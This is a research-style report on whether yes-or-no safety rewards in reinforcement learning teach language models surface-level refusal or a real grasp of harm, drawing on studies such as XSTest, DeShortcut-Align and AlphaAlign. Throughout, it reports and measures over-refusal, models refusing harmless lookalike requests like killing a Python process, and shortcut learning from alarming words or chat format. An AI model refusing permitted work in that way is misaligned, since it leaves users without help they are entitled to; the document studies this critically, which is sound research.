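# Do Coarse Binary Safety Rewards Teach Surface Refusal or an Understanding of Harm?

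## How a yes-or-no safety reward trains a language model

A binary safety reward is a training signal of 1 or 0 that records a yes-or-no judgement about safety. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, use it to teach a model to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The signal takes little work to produce because it needs only a verdict, not an explanation of the danger or an ideal answer to copy. Researchers disagree about what a model learns from it. Some think the training brings out an understanding of harm that the model already has. Others think it mostly teaches the model to refuse in response to surface features, such as frightening words or the layout of a chat. A third group is less concerned with how coarse the reward is than with what it measures, and wants it to grade the content of the answer instead of the act of refusing.

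### The training loop

A language model starts as a program that continues text. It learns from a very large body of documents to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and it writes by drawing tokens one after another. Two further stages usually turn it into a chatbot. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers that people or other models wrote. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes this order as the standard pipeline.

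In each round of reinforcement learning, the training software picks a prompt and has the model write several answers, which differ because the model draws its tokens at random. A grader (a set of rules, a classifier or another language model) gives each answer a reward. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable. Over many rounds, the model's answers shift towards those the grader accepts.

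A common recipe for the update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against the other answers to the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of faulty graders, give the formula as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where r_i is the reward of answer i, μ and σ are the mean and the standard deviation of all the rewards in its group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result, A_i, is the answer's advantage: its distance above or below the group's average, in standard deviations.

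Suppose the model writes eight answers to a harmful prompt. Six refuse and earn a reward of 1, and two comply and earn 0, so the mean reward is 0.75. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides by the group size when computing the standard deviation, which here gives √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433. Each refusal has an advantage of 0.25/0.433, about +0.58, and each compliance has one of −0.75/0.433, about −1.73. The update makes the refusals somewhat more likely and the compliances much less likely. The rarer outcome always has the advantage of larger magnitude. With seven refusals and one compliance, the advantages would be +0.38 and −2.65.

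If all eight answers are refusals, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and there is no update. The same happens if all eight comply. (Some versions add a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model, which can still change the parameters, but *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations drop it.) To avoid training on such prompts, the Chinese developer Qwen (2025) generated eight answers to each prompt before training a small model with a relative of GRPO, and threw out the prompts on which all eight were safe or all eight unsafe. Once the model reliably gets a prompt right, for whatever reason, the reward on that prompt no longer changes the model.

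The advantage is also the same for every token of an answer, and in the example it is the same for all six refusals. One refusal may follow from a correct account of who would get hurt and another from the presence of the word "poison", but GRPO reinforces both equally. As Gupta and Joshi put it, the method amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including the checker's mistakes.

### What the bit records

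A yes-or-no safety judgement can be about whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is a refusal, or whether the content of the answer is unsafe. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), a moderation tool with a separate output for each judgement, shows why one cannot replace another. Asked how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, a model may explain the command or may refuse, saying it cannot assist with violence. Both answers are harmless, so a content check passes both, and only a refusal check detects that the second answer failed the user. People also find some of these judgements harder than others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, *WildGuard*'s annotators reached 0.72 on refusal, 0.55 on the harmfulness of the prompt and 0.50 on the harmfulness of the answer.

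A reward can use one of these judgements or combine them, and the choice decides which behaviour pays:

| Prompt and answer | Reward for any refusal | Reward for safe content | Reward for refusing only prompts with a "harmful" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, refusal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful prompt, harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful prompt, safe advice without a refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
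| Harmless prompt, refusal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless prompt, useful answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), each training prompt is labelled harmful or benign, and a simple program checks the final answer for set phrases such as "Sorry, I can't comply". A match raises the safety reward if the prompt is harmful and lowers it if the prompt is benign. This phrase matching is crude, but *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) calls it the most common conventional way to judge harmfulness. AlphaAlign supplements the safety reward with a separate helpfulness score for benign prompts only.

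Qwen tried using the content judgement alone as the reward. An answer earned 1 if a classifier, Qwen3Guard, rated both the model's reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. All the training prompts were harmful, and as the table shows, this kind of reward never penalizes a refusal. After training, WildGuard rated 100% of the model's answers safe and counted 95 to 97% of them as refusals. Most of the test prompts were harmful too, so many of those refusals may have been appropriate, but the reward gave the model no reason to refuse only when appropriate. Some moderation tools also treat refusals as safe by design. When *GLiGuard* (2026) detects a refusal, it automatically labels the answer "safe".

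Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a combined reward used to train a production model. A judge model labels each response as an answer, a refusal or a pivot (a turn towards something safer). On harmless requests, an answer passes and a refusal or pivot fails. On harmful requests, the verdicts are reversed. For a jailbreak, a request disguised to get past safety training, the judge also receives the plain intent behind the request, which the model in training does not see.

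### Two rules that earn the same reward

Even a combined reward with no errors can leave open what the model learns. For example, a model might learn to "refuse if the wording is alarming" or to "refuse if the request would cause harm". Both rules can be scored as Reflection AI does.

| Prompt | Rule about wording | Rule about harm | Behaviour that earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" | refuse | refuse | refuse |
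| "How can I steal a parked car?" | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| "How do I bake sourdough bread?" | answer | answer | answer |
| "What is the capital of Peru?" | answer | answer | answer |
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | refuse | answer | answer |

On the poison, car, bread and Peru prompts, both rules produce the same behaviour and earn full reward. Training on these four alone would favour neither rule, and a developer could not tell from the reward curve which one the model had learned. The Python prompt is a lookalike, a harmless request that shares words with harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) notes that it contains the phrase "how to kill a python". A model following the rule about wording earns 0 on this prompt, while one following the rule about harm earns 1.

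A harmful request can also be free of frightening words. A model that reacts to wording would help a user who asks, "How can I read my sister's messages without her noticing?"

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the same point in general terms in *DeShortcut-Align*. They separate a prompt's intent, which determines whether the request is harmful, from surface cues, which merely accompany harm in the training data. These cues include alarming words and chat formatting, the hidden markers that software wraps around a user's message. If nearly all the safety examples carry these markers, they can become a signal to refuse. In the training runs the researchers traced, reliance on format appeared before reliance on words.

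Developers know about this ambiguity and add harmless lookalikes to the training data. A model that refuses based on surface features alone would fail on those prompts, though it could pass the Python prompt by learning an exception for Python. The proportion of harmless tasks also matters. Reflection AI mixed one harmless task with every five harmful ones, and on such a mixture a model that refused everything would still pass five tasks in six.

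### Counting failures

The most common measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of attempts to obtain a harmful answer that succeed. A model that refuses everything scores zero, the best possible result, but *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes such a model as "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". For this reason, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) holds that a fall in attack success means nothing without the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on this second measure, the worst possible result.

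In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 open models between over-refusal (the share of harmless prompts refused) and harmful compliance (the share of toxic prompts that draw unsafe content). On one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of harmless prompts and complied harmfully on 29.71% of toxic ones, while Llama-3-8B's rates were 11.12% and 0.30%. Airavata, a model for Hindi, did badly on both, with 40.70% and 11.70%, and Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on each. A high refusal rate therefore does not show that a model refuses the right things, and Qwen-2.5-7B's results suggest that a model can be cautious without refusing many harmless prompts, at least on that benchmark.

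Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the mere readiness to say yes. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and FA the share of safe ones. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)]$$

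where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination; a lower c means greater willingness to refuse. A model that refuses 90% of unsafe and 10% of safe requests has a d′ of about 2.6 and a c of 0. One that refuses 98% and 31% looks safer on attacks, yet its d′ is also about 2.6. It has only become readier to refuse, with c at about −0.8.

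Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models and found that instructions in the system prompt (the standing text a developer places before a conversation) mostly changed how readily the models refused. All 13 refused more readily when told to refuse unsafe requests than when told to answer directly, while d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, changed little and inconsistently. The same check applies to training. Reflection AI report that in the reinforcement learning stage for Beam, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% and compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%, both relative to the earlier model. These results are consistent with the model simply becoming readier to refuse, although relative changes alone cannot rule out some gain in discrimination. A later stage, which merged this model's behaviour with that of a more capable one, undid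 much of the shift.

### What would count as understanding harm

This report uses "understanding" to mean success on tests that a model can fail. Such success does not settle whether a machine understands anything in the philosophical sense. Four tests matter for the dispute.

The most direct test uses matched prompts. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?", and made 200 unsafe counterparts with minimal edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". A model fails if it treats both prompts in a pair alike. With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 (2023) refused 38% of the safe prompts outright, including 24 of the 25 that mentioned a safe setting such as a video game. GPT-4 refused 6.4% of the safe prompts and all but one of the unsafe ones. The later benchmark *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025)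 uses the same design, with prompts it describes as "lexically unsafe but semantically safe".

A model that responds to harm should respond the same way when only the prompt's format changes. Liu and colleagues removed the chat markers from harmful prompts without changing the requests. Safety scores dropped across their benchmarks, which a rule based only on harm would not explain.

Researchers can also test whether the model has an internal representation of harm that affects its behaviour. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, can separate harmful from harmless prompts even in base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. A model can therefore contain information about harm without that information affecting its behaviour. A stricter test is to alter the representation and check whether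 the model's answers change. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) does this with signals specific to one category of harm and finds that they can induce refusal, more strongly in some of its three models than in others.

The remaining test is whether the model distinguishes degrees of severity. A model that understands harm should treat an insult as less serious than a weapon recipe, although a binary reward may label both "harmful". Testing this requires finer labels than the reward supplies. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) used human ratings of prompts and answers on a four-level scale from safe to high severity. The answer was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. A pass-or-fail score hides many of these differences, because a low-severity answer to a high-severity prompt may still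 count as harmful.

A model can pass some of these tests and fail others. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set to zero the parameters that most supported harmful answers, about one in every 100,000 to 200,000. The altered models produced far less harmful content under attack and could still recognize harmful requests and explain the risks. But they also became more cautious with harmless requests, and refused more ordinary questions about financial advice.

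## The view that coarse rewards teach surface refusal

The argument is that training settles on the easiest rule that earns the reward, which in safety data is often a rule about wording or format, and that once this rule earns nearly full reward, a better one can add little. The XSTest team diagnosed over-refusal similarly in 2023. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) summarizes their diagnosis as "lexical overfitting", meaning that a model reacts more to certain words than to what the request means.

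### Why the easiest feature wins

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules before complicated ones, or instead of them. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate two classes using that feature alone. They built datasets in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly, then scrambled one kind of feature at a time after training. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling the complex ones barely changed it. The networks still relied on the simple feature over the complex ones when noise limited its accuracy to 95% and the complex ones remained perfect.

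Safety training seems to offer the same choice, because it is easier to detect the word "bomb" in a prompt than to judge whether an answer would help someone hurt people. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) lists specific words and phrases among the features that let a language model predict text without deeper analysis. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that language models' predictions track the frequency of single words very early in training. It also raises the possibility that networks instead favour whatever patterns occur most often, and that simple patterns just happen to be common. Safety data can hardly separate the two explanations, because alarming words are both easy to detect and frequent in harmful prompts.

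The analogy is weak in one respect, because Shah and colleagues trained networks from scratch on artificial data and only conjecture that their findings apply more widely. A language model has already read a vast amount of text when safety training begins, so it may detect "this would hurt someone" as easily as "this contains the word bomb".

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the number needed to record what the rule fails to predict. A complex rule is preferred only when it saves more bits on the second part than it adds to the first. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rule about harm takes 1,000 more bits to state than the rule about wording, and saves 5 bits on every lookalike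 prompt. The harm rule then gives the shorter description only if the training set holds more than 200 lookalikes. If the set holds none, the wording rule gives the shorter description, however many harmful prompts there are.

### How learning can stall

Gradient starvation explains why a network might stay with the simple rule. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it for frequent features that slow the learning of rare ones. Take a classifier that computes the probability p of the correct label from two features, x₁ and x₂, with weights w₁ and w₂. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the size of the update to w₂ is proportional to

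$$(1 - p)\,x_2$$

At the start p is 0.5, so the error term 1 − p is 0.5. If the network then learns to use x₁ alone and p rises to 0.993, the error term falls to 0.007 and updates to w₂ become about 70 times smaller. The network then learns to use the second feature very slowly, even though that feature may be just as informative as before.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) turns this into a definition. Let s₁ be the strength of feature 1 in the data and z₂* the trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

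$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

so that strengthening one feature weakens what the network learns about the other. The proof covers two interacting features of unequal strength, a yes-or-no classification task and a simplified, nearly linear network. In a small demonstration with a 500-unit network, a slight shift of the data points made one axis sufficient to separate the classes, and the network then ignored the other axis. Longer training and several standard remedies did not change this.

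Reinforcement learning has a different loss, but a similar stall can occur. As the previous section explained, GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all the sampled answers earn the same reward. If a model refuses a prompt with probability p and the software samples four answers, the chance of getting a mixture of refusals and compliances is

$$1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4$$

At p = 0.5, this is 87.5%. At p = 0.99, it is 3.9%.

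Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a case in which a saturated shortcut helped models learn the true rule. They trained small transformers to decide whether the sum of five integers was odd or even, a task with a shortcut that used only the largest integer. When the shortcut worked on half the training examples, and so carried no information, none of 30 runs with a two-layer, two-head model learned the true rule. When it worked on 90%, 23 of 30 did. The likely mechanism is starvation in reverse, in which examples that fit the shortcut soon stop producing updates and the exceptions drive the rest of training. One-layer models showed no such benefit, and most kept using the shortcut.

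Escaping the shortcut this way depends on the exceptions producing large updates. They do in supervised training, where a confidently wrong prediction has the greatest error. But with GRPO, if a model refuses a harmless lookalike in all four sampled answers, all four earn 0 and the prompt produces no update. The model has to sample a useful answer before the reward can reinforce it. A shortcut learned early could therefore be harder to remove with GRPO than with supervised fine-tuning.

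### Three phases of safety training

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues applied these ideas to safety training. In symbols, their split of a prompt X into intent C and surface cues S is

$$X = (C, S), \qquad S = S_{\text{format}} \cup S_{\text{words}}$$

During a reinforcement learning run, the researchers tracked the reward, the over-refusal rate, the size of the learning signal and the "format gap", which is the drop in safety when they removed the chat markers from harmful prompts.

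Reward, over-refusal and the format gap all rose until about step 40. Liu and colleagues infer that the model had learned to give a safe response whenever the chat format was present. From then until about step 100, the format gap narrowed while over-refusal kept rising, which they interpret as the model shifting from responding to the format to responding to alarming words. After step 100, the reward levelled off near its maximum and the learning signal shrank sharply, a phase they call gradient starvation.

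The curves fit this account, but they also fit a simpler one, in which the model was just becoming more likely to refuse anything that sounded sensitive. That would also explain why over-refusal rose throughout the first two phases. The signal would fade even if the model had learned the correct rule instead of a shortcut, because it would still earn full reward and stop learning.

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues use a simplified calculation to explain why safety training should be more prone to shortcuts than training on mathematics. Correct answers to maths problems differ widely, so a rule that ignores a problem's content leaves a large error, which forces further learning. The correct answers to harmful requests are nearly all the same refusal, so a model can eliminate the error by refusing in response to any feature the prompts share. They offer this as intuition, not as a theorem.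 The calculation assumes that nearly every training prompt calls for a refusal. With enough harmless prompts in the mixture, the correct answers would vary again.

### What happened to over-refusal

Several benchmarks measure over-refusal with lookalike prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes five of them:

| Benchmark | Harmless prompts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | Written by hand and checked by experts |
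| OKTest | 300 | Written by GPT-4 around toxic words, then reviewed by people |
| CoCoNot | 379 | Expanded by GPT-4 from handwritten examples |
| OR-Bench (hard subset) | 1,319 | Written by a language model around toxic words, then checked by several models |
| PHTest | 3,269 | Written by an automatic tool, then checked by GPT-4 |

Because the prompts are meant to sound toxic, these benchmarks are good at detecting reliance on alarming words but less informative about refusals of bland requests. Their results also don't necessarily correlate with safety. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* cites OR-Bench as evidence that safety and over-refusal are strongly linked across models, but Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance.

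Liu and colleagues took 100 harmless prompts each from XSTest, OKTest and a similar collection, FalseReject. They counted any answer short of full, direct help as an over-refusal, so an unneeded warning could count too. "Defence" in the next table is the percentage of harmful prompts on which the model avoided a harmful answer, averaged over three other benchmarks. The 7B and 14B models are distilled versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

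| Model | Safety training | Defence (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Format gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | none | 46.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 7B | supervised fine-tuning | 90.2 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| 7B | GRPO | 99.9 | 74.3 | 6.5 |
| 14B | none | 60.9 | 3.0 | −1.3 |
| 14B | supervised fine-tuning | 95.4 | 45.0 | 7.6 |
| 14B | GRPO | 99.5 | 42.3 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | none | 70.8 | 12.3 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | supervised fine-tuning | 94.8 | 43.0 | 15.8 |
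| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 99.6 | 34.0 | 13.5 |

GRPO made the 7B model's defence nearly perfect but raised over-refusal from 1.7% to 74.3%. The model still solved 91.8% of the problems on a mathematics benchmark, down from 92.8%, so it had not started to refuse everything. It had learned to separate requests that sound sensitive from plain ones, which is much easier than separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

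Liu and colleagues tested this with 150 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless prompt that GPT-4o wrote using the words that most affected the model's refusals. The GRPO-trained 7B model defended against 98.7% of the harmful prompts and failed to help with 94.7% of the harmless ones. If both figures are treated as refusal rates, d′, the measure of discrimination from the previous section, is only about 0.6. The model trained with their own method, DeShortcut-Align, had rates of 98.0% and 32.7%, for a d′ of about 2.5. The comparison favors DeShortcut-Align because the procedure that produced the harmless test prompts also produced its harmless training prompts.

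### Is the reward or the choice of prompts to blame?

DeShortcut-Align adds a set of harmless prompts and a format-consistency loss term to ordinary training. To build the prompts, the researchers hide one token of a harmful prompt at a time and measure how much the model's probability of giving a particular refusal changes. GPT-4o then writes a harmless request around the tokens that caused the largest changes. For a prompt about insider trading, these tokens included "unpublished" and "reveal" but also "knowledge" and "Begin", so the cues are not always frightening words. The format-consistency term prevents the model from attending to the chat markers and penalizes it if the safe answer it just gave then becomes unlikely.

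The researchers tested each addition separately on the 7B model with GRPO:

| Training | Defence (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Format gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 99.9 | 74.3 | 6.5 |
| With the harmless prompts only | 98.4 | 28.7 | 12.9 |
| With the consistency term only | 99.3 | 70.0 | 2.6 |
| With both | 97.1 | 31.0 | 3.6 |

The harmless prompts account for almost all of the fall in over-refusal, and the consistency term has little effect on it. The harmless prompts also nearly doubled the format gap. This gives some support to the idea of competing shortcuts, since a model that can no longer rely on words may rely more on format.

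The reward was equally coarse in all four runs. GPT-4o scored each output 0, 0.5 or 1, and a separate check for broken formatting could reduce the score to 0. On harmful prompts, GPT-4o gave half a point for safe reasoning and half for a safe answer. On harmless prompts, it gave half a point for a helpful answer and half for recognizing why the request might look sensitive. This reward is not strictly binary, but it is still far too coarse to convey what makes a request harmful.

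In their appendices, Liu and colleagues list 400 harmful prompts and 220 harmless ones for the 4B and 7B models. All 220 harmless prompts come from the procedure that the "GRPO alone" run leaves out, and the appendices list no others for reinforcement learning. The baseline therefore most likely trained only on harmful requests, and the half of the reward that penalizes over-refusal never applied. Under those conditions, refusing every request is an optimal policy, and it would remain optimal with a finer safety reward.

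An earlier experiment supports this reading. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a graded reward that fell as a moderation service's harmfulness score for the answer rose. When they trained a small model with a safety reward on harmful prompts only, the reward quickly saturated, the answers became much shorter and the model refused harmless requests too. Mixing in ordinary requests, with a separate reward for helpfulness, prevented this. Adding harmless prompts that look harmful, taken from OR-Bench, lowered refusals further without reducing safety. It is still hard to combine low over-refusal with strong defence. When Liu and colleagues ran this recipe on their 7B benchmarks, over-refusal was only 12.3%, but defence was 79.0%.

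Kim and Kumar, two of the same researchers, later argued that better prompts are not enough. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), they contend that a single reward for a whole output cannot distinguish good reasoning from bad when both end in similar answers, and that the reasoning then becomes a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models and found that the reasoning mostly stayed safe, and that when it turned harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too. This is weak evidence of a rubber stamp, because a model that understood the danger would also have little reason to explore harmful ideas on a plainly harmful prompt. Kim and Kumar themselves mix harmless prompts into training to prevent a collapse into refusals.

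So most of the rise to 74.3% seems to come from the prompts. But even with the harmless prompts, the 7B model over-refused 28.7% of the time, compared with 1.7% before safety training. The coarse reward may explain some of that increase, but 220 prompts may also be too few, and the experiments do not separate these explanations.

### Does training create the dependence on format?

The evidence for a format shortcut is more mixed than the three-phase story suggests. Qwen3-4B had a format gap of 13.8 points before Liu and colleagues trained it and 13.5 points after GRPO, so their training cannot have created the gap, although Qwen's earlier training may have. GRPO raised the model's defence by 28.8 points with the chat markers and 29.1 points without them, averaged over the three benchmarks.

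The average combines changes in opposite directions. The gap shrank from 27.8 to 9.9 points on StrongReject, a set of requests that violate usage policies, but grew from 8.7 to 26.5 points on harmful requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

The effect is clearer in other models. GRPO widened the gap from 1.2 to 6.5 points on the 7B model, and from −1.3 to 11.7 on the 14B model. Supervised fine-tuning of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B widened it from 6.3 points to an average of 23.8 over three runs that varied little. Training can therefore increase a model's dependence on format. But on the 7B model, defence without the markers rose from 45.2% to 93.4% under GRPO, so most of what the model learned about refusing did not depend on the markers.

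Some of the safety lost in a format gap may come from confusion over who is speaking, rather than from a shortcut about safety. Chat markers show the model where the user's message ends and its own answer begins. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a request for fake shop reviews, a model without the markers first continues writing as the user and then complies. Their own model also begins by continuing the request, but it recovers and refuses.

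### How refusal spreads to harmless prompts

Two studies from March 2026 examine how training on harmful prompts changes a model's response to harmless ones. Most of their results come from supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that a harmful request is mostly harmless text. "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" contains the ordinary phrases "can you help me" and "create a video", and training a model to refuse the request also teaches it to associate those phrases with refusal. The researchers used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each training prompt and called what remained a refusal trigger. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They then rewrote each trigger at three levels, each further from the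 original.

Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards removed refused 3.6% of the triggers. After supervised fine-tuning on harmful prompts alone, it refused all of the triggers and 96.4% of the most distant rewrites, which is close to blanket refusal. When training gave most of the weight to harmless examples, the model refused 71.4% of the triggers and 45.4% of the most distant rewrites. It refused less often as distance from the harmful training prompts grew, as expected if the model has tied refusal to the harmless content in those prompts.

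The researchers also compared two sources of harmless examples. One was Alpaca, a general set of about 22,000 instructions and answers. The other held only 248 examples built from the triggers. They ran the comparison with supervised fine-tuning and, in a single test, with reinforcement learning on a rule-based reward. These are the percentages of harmless prompts that the Llama 3 model refused:

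| Training and harmless data | General chat (Koala) | School maths (GSM8K) | Lookalikes (OR-Bench, hard subset) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 5.0 | 0.0 | 16.8 |
| Supervised, Alpaca | 57.2 | 95.8 | 99.9 |
| Supervised, triggers | 21.1 | 1.0 | 59.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, Alpaca | 6.7 | 0.0 | 98.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, triggers | 4.4 | 0.0 | 57.1 |

The reinforcement learning run with Alpaca is the best evidence for the surface view in either study. Its training data included harmless prompts, so training only on harmful requests cannot explain the result. The model answered every maths problem and nearly all the general chat, yet refused 98.5% of the harmless lookalikes. By the same keyword test, it refused a smaller share, 91.8%, of the harmful requests in another benchmark, SorryBench. Ordinary instructions had trained the model to recognise plainly safe requests,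 but gave it little incentive to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with alarming content.

The same results show that imitation can spread refusal further than a reward does. With identical harmless data, the model refused almost all the maths problems after supervised fine-tuning and none after reinforcement learning.

Training on the triggers reduced refusals of lookalikes to 57.1% in the reinforcement learning test, but the share of SorryBench's harmful requests that the model did not refuse rose from 8.2% to 25.3%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model refusing less in general rather than from better telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

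*Discern Truth from Falsehood* traces the spread of refusal to similarities that a model has before safety training begins. All its experiments use supervised fine-tuning. When a model trains on a refusal to prompt x, the change in its probability of refusing another prompt x′ is roughly proportional to a similarity score:

$$\Delta P(\text{refuse} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

K measures how much the two prompts depend on the same parameters, so when K is high, an update for one also affects the other. The researchers compared 25 toxic prompts, 25 lookalikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The similarity between toxic prompts and lookalikes was high from the start and changed little during fine-tuning.

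Shared words are only part of this similarity. One of the paper's lookalikes asks how to "eliminate jobs at my company", and the toxic prompt shown beside it asks about "terminating people I don't like". The two prompts share a theme but hardly any words. A model that confuses them is reacting to something broader than forbidden words, though still not to harm.

The paper's remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before safety training that pushes the model's internal activity for 250 XSTest lookalikes away from its activity for 500 toxic prompts. Ordinary safety training follows, with 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 refusals. On Qwen2.5-7B, the extra stage raised the share of OR-Bench lookalikes that the model answered from 34% to 71%, while its safety score fell from 95% to 94%. On Llama-3-8B, the share rose from 59% to 85%, and safety fell from 93% to 91%. XSTest is not a fair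 test here because the extra stage uses its prompts.

The researchers also tried the simpler remedy of adding the XSTest lookalikes to the ordinary safety data. On OR-Bench, this raised the share of prompts answered from 34% to 53% on Qwen2.5-7B, but left Llama-3-8B at 59% and lowered the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B from 72% to 69%. Liu and colleagues got a much larger effect from a similar number of harmless prompts, but those prompts made up about a third of the reinforcement learning data and reused words from the harmful training prompts. The XSTest lookalikes were only about 1% of a supervised training set and were not written to share words with its harmful prompts.

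## The view that coarse rewards draw out knowledge the model already has

Before safety training, a language model is trained on text that includes a great deal about how people hurt each other. A yes-or-no label may therefore only have to connect the knowledge the model already has to refusing, rather than teach it what harm is. Researchers call this use of existing knowledge elicitation.

### Why a small signal might be enough

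Marty and colleagues' account of learning as compression can support this view as well as the opposite one. If the model already has a concept of harm, the rule "refuse if the request would cause harm" takes few extra bits to state, and a handful of lookalike prompts could make it a shorter description of the rewards than a rule based on surface features.

The small amount of information in the labels also supports this view. Zhang and colleagues report that AlphaAlign, their method for training with prompt labels, makes a model much safer in fewer than 200 steps. At 16 prompts a step, that is at most 3,200 one-bit labels, or 400 bytes. That is too little to define harm to a system that knew nothing about it, so most of the rule must come from what the model already knows. However, the rule "refuse if the wording is alarming" also draws on what the model has read, and 400 bytes would be enough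 to elicit that rule too.

A yes-or-no reward also depends on prior ability because it can only reinforce what the model already sometimes does. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models for producing one film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which produced it about 3.5% of the time before training, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. When the reward gave partial credit for near misses, models could learn behaviour they had almost never shown before.

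There is also some evidence that a model's own reasons for refusing make good training material. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trains models on refusal reasoning they generate themselves. In a comparison on the same prompts, its average harm rate was 4.5%, against 11.5% for SafePath, which starts the reasoning on harmful prompts with a fixed sentence about thinking of safety first. This suggests that full reasoning works better than a stock sentence, but the comparison does not test whether another model's reasoning would have worked equally well.

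### How AlphaAlign works

AlphaAlign is the most direct attempt to elicit safety knowledge with coarse labels. It wraps each training prompt in a template with instructions to first assess the question's safety in one marked section, then answer in another. If the model judges the question unsafe, it should reply with a set refusal. The template contains no safety policy or list of forbidden topics.

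The safety reward for an output is

$$R_s = \begin{cases} r_f V_f + r_a V_r & \text{if the prompt is harmful} \\ r_f V_f - r_a V_r & \text{if the prompt is benign} \end{cases}$$

V_f is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise. V_r is 1 if the answer matches a listed refusal phrase, such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", and 0 otherwise. The weights r_f and r_a set how much each part counts, and the minus sign penalizes over-refusal. If both weights are 1 and the layout is correct, refusing a harmful prompt earns 2 and answering it earns 1, while refusing a benign prompt earns 0 and answering it earns 1.

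The helpfulness reward, for answers to benign prompts that do not refuse, is

$$R_h = \max(\tilde{r}, 0)$$

Here r̃ is a separate model's score for the answer, normalized within the group of eight answers as in GRPO. A below-average answer gets 0 instead of a penalty, so that a clumsy but appropriate answer does not lose reward to a refusal. Neither reward measures the quality of the safety reasoning. If the reasoning improves, that is because better reasoning leads to higher-reward answers.

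The training set has 3,000 harmful prompts, half of them reworded or placed in a misleading context, and 3,000 benign ones from Dolly, a general collection of instructions. Zhang and colleagues also added XSTest's 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The updates use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is similar to GRPO but scores answers relative to a second network's prediction instead of the group's average.

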